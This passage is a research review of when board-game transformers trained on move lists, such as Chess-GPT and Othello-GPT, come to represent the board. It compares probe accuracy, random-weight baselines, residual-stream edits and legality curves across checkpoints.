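Varying the number of training games has a different problem. Suppose researchers train one network on 2,000 games and another on 32,000, each for 5,000 steps in batches of 1,024. The first network sees every game about 2,560 times and the second about 160 times, so both have plenty of opportunity to memorize their games, especially the first. If the board is easier to decode from the second network, the experiment shows that a greater variety of games helps, but not when either network learned the board.

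An early checkpoint, by contrast, has barely begun to train. Rofin and colleagues trained their network on 5.12 million games and used each one once. After 32,000 games it had seen no game twice, but it had taken only 31 steps. *MetaOthello* used larger batches, so 32,000 games amount to 8 steps, less than 1 per cent of the period in which the learning rate rises to its maximum.

A plot of probe accuracy against the number of training games could be smooth even if every network came to represent the board suddenly, because each point would come from the end of a different training run, after any sudden change. A sharp rise between two dataset sizes would not show that learning was sudden either, because more games might let a network learn general rules, and it could still learn them gradually.

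The number of training steps and the number of distinct games seen are proportional only within a single run that never repeats a game. At any checkpoint of such a run, the number of games seen is the number of steps times the batch size, so plotting accuracy against either gives the same curve. Rofin and colleagues' Othello run never repeats a game, and rerunning it with frequent checkpoints and separate probes for occupancy, owner and flips would take only 5,000 steps.

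## Chess: evidence from probes

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that probes a chess network trained on move lists at several checkpoints. The published scores come from finished networks and from copies with random weights, so, as with Othello, they cover the start and end of training but not the middle. The scores at the start are much higher in chess than in Othello, and the notation affects which facts are hard to learn.

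### A board that mostly stays put

A chess board starts with 32 pieces on fixed squares and a move normally changes only two squares, whereas an Othello board starts nearly empty and its discs keep changing colour. In one chess game that Karvonen and colleagues print, 44 of the 64 squares have the same contents after ten moves by each player as at the start, so a probe that had learned only the starting position would classify 69 per cent of the squares correctly at that point.

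The move list reveals more than this. In the opening 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6, White's bishop captures a knight and a pawn recaptures. Suppose a network records only the latest mention of each square and doesn't track pieces between squares. With PGN, it would have the type and colour of the last piece to arrive on each square, but it would miss every departure, so its record would show White's knight on both g1 and f3. With UCI, it would have every arrival and departure and the player who moved, but not the type of piece.

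| What the network keeps | Squares right | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position only | 52 (81%) | 7 vacated squares, 5 newly occupied |
| PGN, latest arrival on each square | 56 (88%) | 8 empty squares that appear occupied |
| UCI, latest arrival or departure | 59 (92%) | 5 pieces of unknown type |

Four of the five unknown pieces are pawns, so guessing "pawn" each time would raise the UCI score to 63 squares out of 64. Probe accuracy on chess could therefore rise substantially early in training, before the network tracks any piece through two moves.

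The errors also suggest that the order of learning depends on the notation. With UCI, the latest mention of a square is enough to determine its occupancy and colour, and only piece type requires tracing the piece back through earlier moves. With PGN, the hard part is working out which square a piece has left, so accurate occupancy partly depends on piece identity. This is the reverse of the order that seems natural in Othello. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

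In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN computes the board state. Any such algorithm has to work out which square a piece left, which for a bishop, rook or queen can mean checking that the line between the two squares was clear.

### The two ends of the Chess-GPT curve

Karvonen trained two versions of Chess-GPT on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The smaller has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both use vectors of 512 numbers and read up to 1,023 characters of a game, from a vocabulary of 32. Training lasted 600,000 steps, or about nine passes through the games. Afterwards, the smaller network made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time, and the larger one 99.8 per cent.

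The linear probes assign each square to one of 13 classes. Karvonen fitted them on 10,000 games that the network had not seen and tested them on 10,000 more.

| Network | Random weights | Trained, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 75.0% | 99.1% |
| 16 layers | 74.7% | 99.6% |

Probe accuracy peaks after layer 6 in the 8-layer network but does not reach a similar level until layer 12 in the 16-layer network. Six layers are evidently enough to compute the board state quite accurately, but the deeper network spreads the computation over twice as many.

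The random-weight score is less certain than it appears in the table. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's earlier account of the same project, gives about 71 per cent for both designs. The model card *ChessGPT Board Probes*, which covers similar networks with up to 36 layers, gives 65 to 71 per cent. This uncertainty can change whether a checkpoint counts as having acquired the board. A checkpoint that scores 85 per cent has recovered 57 per cent of the headroom above a 65 per cent baseline, which is enough to count, but only 40 per cent above a 75 per cent baseline, which is not.

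The model card also describes a "clear learning progression", but this progression is across layers. The only training length given in the collection's filenames is 600,000 steps, so the collection does not provide a series from different points in training.

Making one would take fairly little compute. The 8-layer network trained in 72 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The first pass through the games, where much of the rise probably happens, is about a tenth of the run and would take less than eight hours. Researchers would need to keep the full run's learning-rate schedule and stop early.

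### Piece types do not start level

Karvonen also reports F1 for each piece type. The table shows the 8-layer network's scores for the pieces of the player to move. The last column gives the midpoint between the random-weight score and 1.

| Contents of the square | Random weights | Trained | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Pawn | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Rook | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
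| Queen | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Knight | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Bishop | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Empty | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Bishops and knights start with the lowest F1 scores, presumably because they tend to leave their starting squares early. If researchers counted a piece type as acquired at an F1 of 0.8, the score for kings would need to rise by 0.12 and the score for bishops by 0.31. Kings could then seem to be acquired first only because they had moved less.

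The opponent's pieces are slightly harder to decode than the player's own, for all six piece types in the 8-layer network and five of the six in the 16-layer one. The network may represent the player's own pieces better because one of them is about to move. Alternatively, the opponent's pieces may be harder to decode because one of them has just moved, and the network has had less text in which to update the board. Separate checkpoint curves for the piece that has just moved and for all other pieces would help distinguish these explanations.

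### Leaving out the easy squares

A probe could score well overall by getting untouched squares right, even if the network represented the rest of the board poorly. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this in the finished 8-layer network by leaving out empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. The linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the finished network also represents pieces that have moved.

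The same exclusion matters far more at the start of training. With random weights, their probe for piece positions scored 0.26, while Karvonen's random-weight scores, which include the unmoved pieces, were between 0.47 and 0.68 depending on the piece type. The two sets use different averages, so the comparison is rough. Still, excluding the unmoved pieces leaves much more room for the score to rise during training.

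A score that leaves out empty squares and unmoved pieces also fails to test whether the network tracks departures. In the opening above, the PGN record is wrong only about squares that are now empty. The score would count only the five pieces that have arrived on new squares, and the record has all five right. A network that did not track departures could therefore get a perfect score. Scoring vacated squares separately would make this failure visible in chess curves. These squares are the closest chess counterpart to flipped discs, since the network has to infer a change that is not recorded in the move.

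### One player's turns at a time

Black and white labels work poorly for chess when a single linear probe has to cover both players' turns, even though each piece keeps its colour for the whole game. Karvonen reached only 86 per cent accuracy with such a probe, compared with 99.2 per cent for the best probe trained on one player's turns. As in Othello-GPT, the labels "mine" and "yours" work better. Karvonen guesses that the network uses the same procedure to choose moves for both sides.

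If one probe is trained with black and white labels on both players' turns, its accuracy could level off near 86 per cent during training, wrongly suggesting that the network never represents the whole board. This may partly explain the low accuracies Balogh and Jelasity reported, because their probes cover both players and read the last layer, where the board is often less decodable than in the middle layers.

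### Type and colour as separate facts

A 13-class score mixes three questions: whether a square is occupied, by which colour, and by which type of piece. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, offer some reason to think that the last two can be separated. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million games in UCI notation and fitted separate linear probes for each phase of a move, such as White's starting square or Black's destination. They report that the weights of a probe for type and colour together are close to the sum of the weights of two simpler probes:

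$$w_{\text{type, colour}} \approx u_{\text{type}} + v_{\text{colour}}.$$

The direction for a white knight is then roughly a "knight" direction plus a "white" direction, so the 12 kinds of piece need only 6 + 2 = 8 vectors. Colour can therefore be clear while type is still vague, and separate curves for colour and type can show this when the joint score does not. If each kind had an unrelated direction, the network would have no common direction for "white", and a curve for colour would mostly reflect how well it had learned the 12 separate pieces.

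Davis and colleagues don't measure how close the approximation is. They also examined a finished network, and a code that separates neatly at the end of training may not have formed in separate stages. Their network would still be good for testing the order, because it takes moves in UCI notation, where colour should be easier to work out than type.

Davis and colleagues' board probes scored 0.78 on the vectors that enter the first layer, 0.90 after layer 3, and 0.95 after layers 6 to 8, then fell slightly. The 0.78 is a useful baseline because these vectors contain only the latest token and its place in the game. The peak is well below Chess-GPT's 99 per cent, although 99.9 per cent of this network's recommended moves are legal. Davis and colleagues took their positions from the last five tokens of each game, when fewer pieces are still on their starting squares, which probably made the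 task harder.

Davis and colleagues also tested for a board representation without training a probe. Different move orders can lead to the same position. If the network represents the position rather than the route to it, its vectors for those move orders should be similar. The cosine similarity of these vectors, minus the average for unrelated positions, rose from 0.04 before the first layer to 0.70 after the last.

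Repeating this comparison at each checkpoint would avoid the question of how much data a probe needs. But games that reach the same position usually share most of their moves, so their vectors might be similar even if the model doesn't represent the board. A fairer baseline would be pairs of games that share as many moves but end in different positions.

### Attacked squares

The searches found only one probe for attacked squares in a move-list network. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on the finished Chess-GPT and on a copy with random weights. They also tested other facts that depend on how pieces attack, always with White to move.

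| Target | F1, random weights | F1, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Piece positions | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Squares the opponent attacks | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Squares the player can legally move to | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| The player is in check | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| The player can capture the enemy queen | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Training closes 97 per cent of the gap between the probe's F1 score on a network with random weights and a perfect score for piece positions, and 78 per cent for attacked squares. This fits the prediction that pieces become decodable before attacks, but it is weak evidence. The scores come from the end of training, and attacked squares could score lower then even if both had started to become decodable at the same step. F1 also depends on how common each answer is.

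The perfect score for check is probably weak evidence that the network computes attacks. PGN marks a check with a plus sign, so the network can copy the answer from the text. Pins and threats to the queen have no such sign, and their scores are much lower. They would be better tests of when a network begins to compute how pieces interact, but they are rare, so their F1 scores are noisier.

### Does the network use the board that the probe finds?

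Karvonen tested this by editing the residual stream. He picked a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, and checked whether the new predictions were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves among those sampled from about 41 per cent to 90.4 per cent for the 8-layer network and 92.0 per cent for the 16-layer one. The share was low before the edit mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. In the smaller network, editing only one layer worked 85.5 per cent of the time at the best layer but only 7.7 per cent at the first. Davis and colleagues obtained a similar result with UCI, where the edit raised the total probability of legal moves from 41 to 89 per cent.

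Balogh and Jelasity reach the opposite conclusion for most of their 24 networks. They had attackers play legal moves as White to try to provoke an illegal reply from the network. One attacker always chose the move that made the board probe least accurate. If the network relied on the board the probe decodes, this attack should have worked well. On the three networks trained on random games with ordinary next-token prediction, it succeeded 89, 78 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with 95, 85 and 67 per cent for an attacker who moved at random.

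The two results conflict less than they seem to. The attack may have found positions where the probe failed even though the network still represented the board. This is plausible because the probe reads the last layer and covers both players' turns. Direct edits are a stronger test, and they show that Chess-GPT uses at least part of the information its probes detect. Neither experiment shows when in training the model starts using it.

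### Asking the network where a piece stands

Toshniwal and colleagues read piece locations without a probe. UCI notation omits the piece type, so during training they inserted the piece's letter before a small random share of the moves. After training, they gave the network an ordinary game followed by "N", and it had to predict the square of a knight that could move. They compared this with the test in which the network receives a starting square and has to predict a legal destination.

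The table shows the results for networks trained on different numbers of games. In both tests, the prompt was about the piece the player actually moved next, and the positions came after 51 to 100 moves.

| Training games | Finds the piece | Finds a legal destination | Legal destination, trained without piece letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
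| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

At every training-set size, the networks located pieces more reliably than they gave legal destinations for them. The gap was wider when the prompt concerned a piece other than the one actually moved. With 200,000 training games, the network located such a piece 99.6 per cent of the time but gave a legal destination only 93.1 per cent of the time. One would expect this difference, because a legal destination depends on the piece's type and what stands in its way as well as its location.

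Each row is a separate network at the end of its run, so this is still not an order in training time. The networks also differ in how long they trained. They made up to ten passes in batches of 60, so the one with the fewest games took at most 2,500 steps and the one with the most games about 33,000.

The piece letters make it possible to ask the network about pieces, but they also teach it about pieces, so a network trained with them would probably learn piece identity earlier than one trained on plain UCI. With 15,000 games, adding the letters raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0 to 88.4 per cent (last column), but with 200,000 games this effect had disappeared. Prompts would be a convenient check at each checkpoint because they need no new classifier, but the resulting dates would apply only to networks trained with the letters.

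### AlphaZero as the nearest series over training

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* remains the closest full study over training. For each chess concept, McGrath and colleagues plotted probe accuracy against layer and training step. These "what-when-where" plots show whether a concept became easier to decode during training and whether it moved to a different layer.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, gives the example of the bishop pair, which means that a player still has both bishops. AlphaZero receives the board as input, so this information was available from the first step of training, but the network represented it most clearly very late in training, in the middle and later layers. Perhaps this is because the bishop pair only becomes valuable to a player who is already strong.

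Chess-GPT has to infer from the text of the game that a bishop has been captured, so the bishop pair cannot become fully decodable until the network tracks at least that much of the game. Karvonen and colleagues' probe for the bishop pair scored 1.00 on the trained network and 0.82 on one with random weights. The random-weight score is probably high because whether a player still has both bishops correlates closely with the length of the game.

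AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, so its training data also change as it learns. A concept might appear late because the early games contained few positions in which it mattered. Chess-GPT trains on a fixed collection of games, so this would not explain when concepts appear in it. The AlphaZero plots are a good model for presenting a series of probes, but they cannot show when board state first becomes decodable in a network trained only on moves.

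## When legal play appears, compared with when the board can be read

Checking whether a network plays legally takes a rules engine but no probe, and researchers have published legality scores for several checkpoints where they have not published board probes. These scores do not reliably show when the board representation formed, because a network can play legally without an accurate one.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the legality of an Othello move depends on discs across the whole board, not on a simple feature of the previous move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. On this account, legal play would appear when the board state becomes decodable or later.

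A network needs to know much less than the whole board to find one legal move. An Othello move is legal if it outflanks discs along even one line, so a network can find a legal move by reading that line correctly, even if it is wrong about the rest of the board. Late in the game it may need even less. With five empty squares and three legal moves, a network that tracks only occupancy and picks an empty square at random plays legally 60 per cent of the time. Legal play could therefore appear in training before the board can be decoded accurately. It could also appear well after, if the board becomes decodable before later layers learn to use it.

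### Learning the rules with the board in view

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tracked legal play during the training of a 270-million-parameter network. Its input is a FEN string, a standard notation that gives the contents of every square and whose turn it is, so the network never has to infer the board. It learns from about 525 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish.

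At the start of training, the network spreads its probability almost evenly over all moves. In one puzzle plotted at three stages of training, the probability first concentrates on the player's own pieces and ends up mostly on one knight. A FEN string writes White's pieces as capital letters and Black's as lower case, so moving only one's own pieces is probably among the easiest rules to learn. A network that reads move lists would first have to determine where those pieces are, so it might learn the rules in a different order.

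On 1,000 puzzles, the network's top move becomes legal first, and the total probability of all legal moves approaches 1 later. Mészáros and colleagues describe this as learning to produce one legal move and then to identify all of them. The two measures would tend to improve in this order anyway, because the top move can be legal while most of the probability is on illegal moves, but the total cannot get close to 1 unless the top move is nearly always legal. A network could also reach a total of 1 by putting all the probability on a single legal move, so a high total does not show that it has identified every legal move.

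Most of the change happened in the first million of 10 million training steps, or about half a pass through the data. On puzzles with positions unlike any in training, such as boards with three white queens, the finished network's top move was legal 99.6 per cent of the time. All four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, so even though the network was given the board, its remaining errors concerned attacks on the king.

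### Piece movement without the reply to check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied king safety separately from the other rules, in networks that read move lists. They trained the networks on Lichess games with one token per move. A player is in check on about 7 per cent of boards. The replies to check stay in the input, but the loss counts only a fraction $f$ of the network's predictions of them, and $f$ can be zero.

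They measure king-safety competence when the player is in check as

$$q = \frac{\text{probability of legal moves}}{\text{probability of legal moves} + \text{probability of king-unsafe moves}}.$$

A king-unsafe move follows the piece's movement rules but leaves the player's own king in check. The measure $q$ excludes moves that no piece could make, so it measures king safety separately from piece movement.

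Marosi and Antal plot $q$ against background loss, the prediction error on held-out positions outside check, to compare networks at equal general progress. Networks of different sizes follow nearly the same curve. With full training, $q$ levels off near 0.66 for a while before climbing further. Keeping only 10 per cent of the replies delayed the climb. Networks with 9.7 million to 3.0 billion parameters had to reach a background loss 0.29 to 0.49 nats lower before $q$ passed levels of 0.70 and above. In the smallest network, removing the same number of targets at random caused no delay.

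A simple formula predicts the effect. If $L$ is the background loss, the odds of a legal reply are

$$\text{odds}(L,f) = f\,\text{odds}(L,1) + (1-f)\,\text{odds}(L,0).$$

Suppose that in some position the odds of a legal reply are 9 to 1 after full training and 1 to 1 after training without any replies. A network that trains on a tenth of the replies should then have odds of $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$, or a 64 per cent chance. For 15 of the 9.7M networks, this formula predicted the drop in log odds to within about 0.04, with no fitted parameters.

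General progress alone raised these odds only slightly. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the odds rose by a factor of 5 with full training, but only by a factor of 1.5 when training included no replies to check.

A 64M network that never trained on replies to check learned how pieces move without learning that a check must be answered. When in check, it put 44 per cent of its probability on legal replies and 48 per cent on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, so about 92 per cent went to moves that followed the rules for the piece. With full training, the share on moves that failed to answer the check was 2 per cent.

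Marosi and Antal then restored the missing replies to the loss. Eight training steps, about a million tokens, changed the predictions a great deal:

| Share of probability when in check | Before | After eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that ignore the check | 48% | 14% |
| Legal king moves | 20% | 47% |
| All legal moves | 44% | 73% |

The network's ranking of the legal replies hardly changed. Before these steps, the legal reply it ranked highest was the move played in 64 per cent of positions with more than one legal reply, compared with 68 per cent after full training and 30 per cent by chance.

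### Attack knowledge that the legality score misses

A second experiment suggests that the network had learned something about attacks as well as piece movement. Marosi and Antal trained networks only on games in which no check occurs, then tested them on the first check of other games. They looked for pairs of positions where the same piece could make the same two quiet moves, A and B. On one board A answered the check and B left the king attacked, and on the other it was the reverse. The score was the share of pairs with both boards right, so a network that always prefers the more common move scores zero because it gets only one board right in each pair.

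| Parameters | Probability of legal replies, no-check games | Both boards right, no-check games | Both boards right, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7M | 45% | 65% | 93% |
| 24M | 48% | 70% | 96% |
| 64M | 51% | 75% | 97% |
| 163M | 52% | 78% | 97% |

The networks trained on games without checks assigned only about half of their probability to legal replies, yet they usually preferred the legal move on both boards. They must therefore have had some information about which moves leave a king attacked. They could have learned it from ordinary positions, because a king may not move onto an attacked square and a pinned piece may not expose its king. In the 9.7M networks, leaving out the targets in such positions reduced what the networks learned about king safety from the rest of the games by 63 per cent, compared with 19 and 33 per cent for two random sets of positions.

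The results for board pairs depend somewhat on the sample, with scores falling to between 57 and 72 per cent when each game contributed to at most one pair. There was also only one training run per size. Piece movement still seems separable from the rule about answering check, but the evidence that it is separable from attack knowledge is much weaker, because some attack knowledge was present all along. These results fit the argument that attacks depend on piece identity, but the experiments do not show when either one appears during training.

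The rule about check may itself consist of several rules. Marosi and Antal gave the 9.7M network from the no-check games 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. The probability of legal replies rose from 57 to 90 per cent for other knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 per cent in positions where every legal reply was a block. Examples of blocks raised the probability in those positions to 89 per cent, but did not help with knight checks. If the network learns king moves and blocks separately, this could also explain why $q$ levels off partway through ordinary training.

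### Progress before the score moves

A network can also be learning while its legality curve is flat. Marosi and Antal restored a skill's missing targets at many checkpoints and measured how much training the network then needed to acquire the skill. In 207 runs, from chess and other domains, scores had barely risen from the floor. Comparing the scores of two such runs showed which needed more training in only 53 per cent of pairs, hardly better than chance. A prediction based on how well a fully trained network did at the same background loss was right for 85 per cent.

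Starting from the latest chess checkpoints, the network needed less than 1 per cent of the tokens required to train from scratch, not counting a short warm-up. As a control, the team replaced the correct replies with a fixed scramble of the move labels. The two rules were equally hard to learn from scratch, but from the existing checkpoints the scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the correct one. The earlier training had therefore prepared the network for the correct rule in particular.

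Marosi and Antal also isolated the weight change that the restored replies had caused in 64M networks after 226 million tokens of training, and added it to other checkpoints of the same run without further training. It raised the probability of legal replies to at least 58 per cent at every later checkpoint, but only from 28 to 37 per cent at the earliest. The change evidently relied on something that the network learned in between. This is probably better tracking of the pieces, though the experiment does not show what it was.

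### Forced moves and passes in Othello

Marosi and Antal fitted their formula, with extra parameters, to four Othello skills. They give the most detail on forced moves, where exactly one square is legal, and forced passes. They trained their networks on random games with a token for passing. For both skills, competence rises as background loss falls, and it rises later when the network trains on fewer of the relevant targets. Without fitted parameters, the formula is less accurate than in chess, with errors of 0.71 logits for passes and 0.32 for forced moves.

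Forced passes are the more interesting of the two, because a player has to pass only if every empty square is illegal. Networks that had never trained to predict a pass reached a 40 per cent probability of passing within about eight steps once passes were restored as training targets. The exceptions were the least advanced checkpoints, one of which had not reached that level after 306 steps. Perhaps the networks already represented that no move was legal and only had to learn to connect this to the pass token. But the probability was measured only in positions where passing is correct, so a network that assigned 40 per cent to passing throughout the late game would also reach that level.

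Marosi and Antal also trained probes on chess and Othello networks and compared them with probes on networks with random weights. They summarize the results as slopes against background loss, across runs that differ only in their random seed. The paper gives no separate accuracy curves for occupancy, ownership, piece identity or attacks, so the probe results do not show whether the board became decodable before or after legal play appeared.

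### Legal checkers with a poorly decodable board

Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, published a legality curve for networks trained to predict the next character of checkers games. At eight points in training, they generated 100 games and stopped each one at its first illegal move. The table shows results for the 8-layer network trained on human games. The last column is the number of legal moves divided by the number attempted.

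| Training steps | Legal moves in 100 games | Games legal throughout | Legal share of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 189 | 0% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1,034 | 0% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 3,482 | 33% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | 3,913 | 54% | 98.8% |
| 50,000 | 4,595 | 86% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 4,576 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 300,000 | 4,733 | 99% | 99.98% |
| 600,000 | 4,808 | 100% | 100% |

After 1,000 steps, less than 0.2 per cent of the run, about nine moves in ten were already legal, but no game was legal throughout. Like whole-board accuracy, the share of fully legal games is an all-or-nothing score, so it makes the same improvement appear to come much later.

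Joshi and colleagues trained board probes only on the finished networks, to classify each of the 32 playable squares as "mine", "yours" or empty. The last column below gives the headroom share, with the best layer of a network with random weights as the baseline.

| Network | Games legal throughout | Best probe accuracy | Random weights | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, human games | 93% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 12% |
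| 4 layers, human games | 100% | 80.0% | 76.1% | 16% |
| 8 layers, human games | 100% | 86.6% | 75.7% | 45% |
| 8 layers, random games | Very few legal moves | 87.2% | 75.7% | 47% |

The board is almost equally decodable from the last two networks, but only one of them plays legally. The network trained on random games produced only around a hundred legal moves, even after 600,000 steps. By contrast, the 2-layer network plays mostly legal games, although its board is barely more decodable than with random weights.

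Both results have other possible explanations. There were only 22,607 human games, and with batches of 100 the network would have trained on each about 2,700 times, so it may have reproduced many of them from memory without tracking the board. The result for random games is strange because a checkers game starts with only seven legal moves, always the same, so a network that has learned anything about the game should get past the first few moves. Something may have gone wrong when the team generated the random games.

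### A perfect board that does not improve legal play

Balogh and Jelasity's 24 chess networks provide a cleaner comparison. On unseen games, between 94.65 and 99.98 per cent of their predicted moves were legal. The team's strongest attacker plays White and always chooses the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, whose predicted moves were legal 99.86 per cent of the time, it drew an illegal move from 97 per cent of starting positions. Against the network that scored 99.98 per cent, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time when the network sampled each token from its four most probable choices.

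These successes include both illegal moves and cases where the network wrongly declared the game over. For the network trained on 10 million random games, illegal moves made up 44.5 of the 97 percentage points. Even so, a legality score from ordinary games is clearly a poor guide to legality in unusual positions. Many of the networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length limit in training, although the rules do not change at that point.

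Balogh and Jelasity trained half the networks to predict both the next move and the board, by adding a linear probe's error to the training loss. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones, which were probed after training.

| Random training games | Board labels during training | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on pieces | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | No | 84.2% | 60.1% | 96.3% |
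| 500,000 | Yes | 98.3% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| 10 million | No | 95.5% | 88.1% | 99.86% |
| 10 million | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.85% |

The extra training made the board almost perfectly decodable but did not make the moves legal any more often. The probes often decoded the board correctly even when the networks played illegal moves. When the attack aimed at the probe made the ordinary network trained on 10 million games play an illegal move, 86 per cent of the time that move was also illegal on the board the probe decoded. With board labels during training, the figure was 95 per cent.

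These probes read the last layer, so training could have formed a complete board there with no later layer to use it. If Balogh and Jelasity had attached the probe to a middle layer, the later layers could have used the improved board to choose moves, and legality might also have improved.
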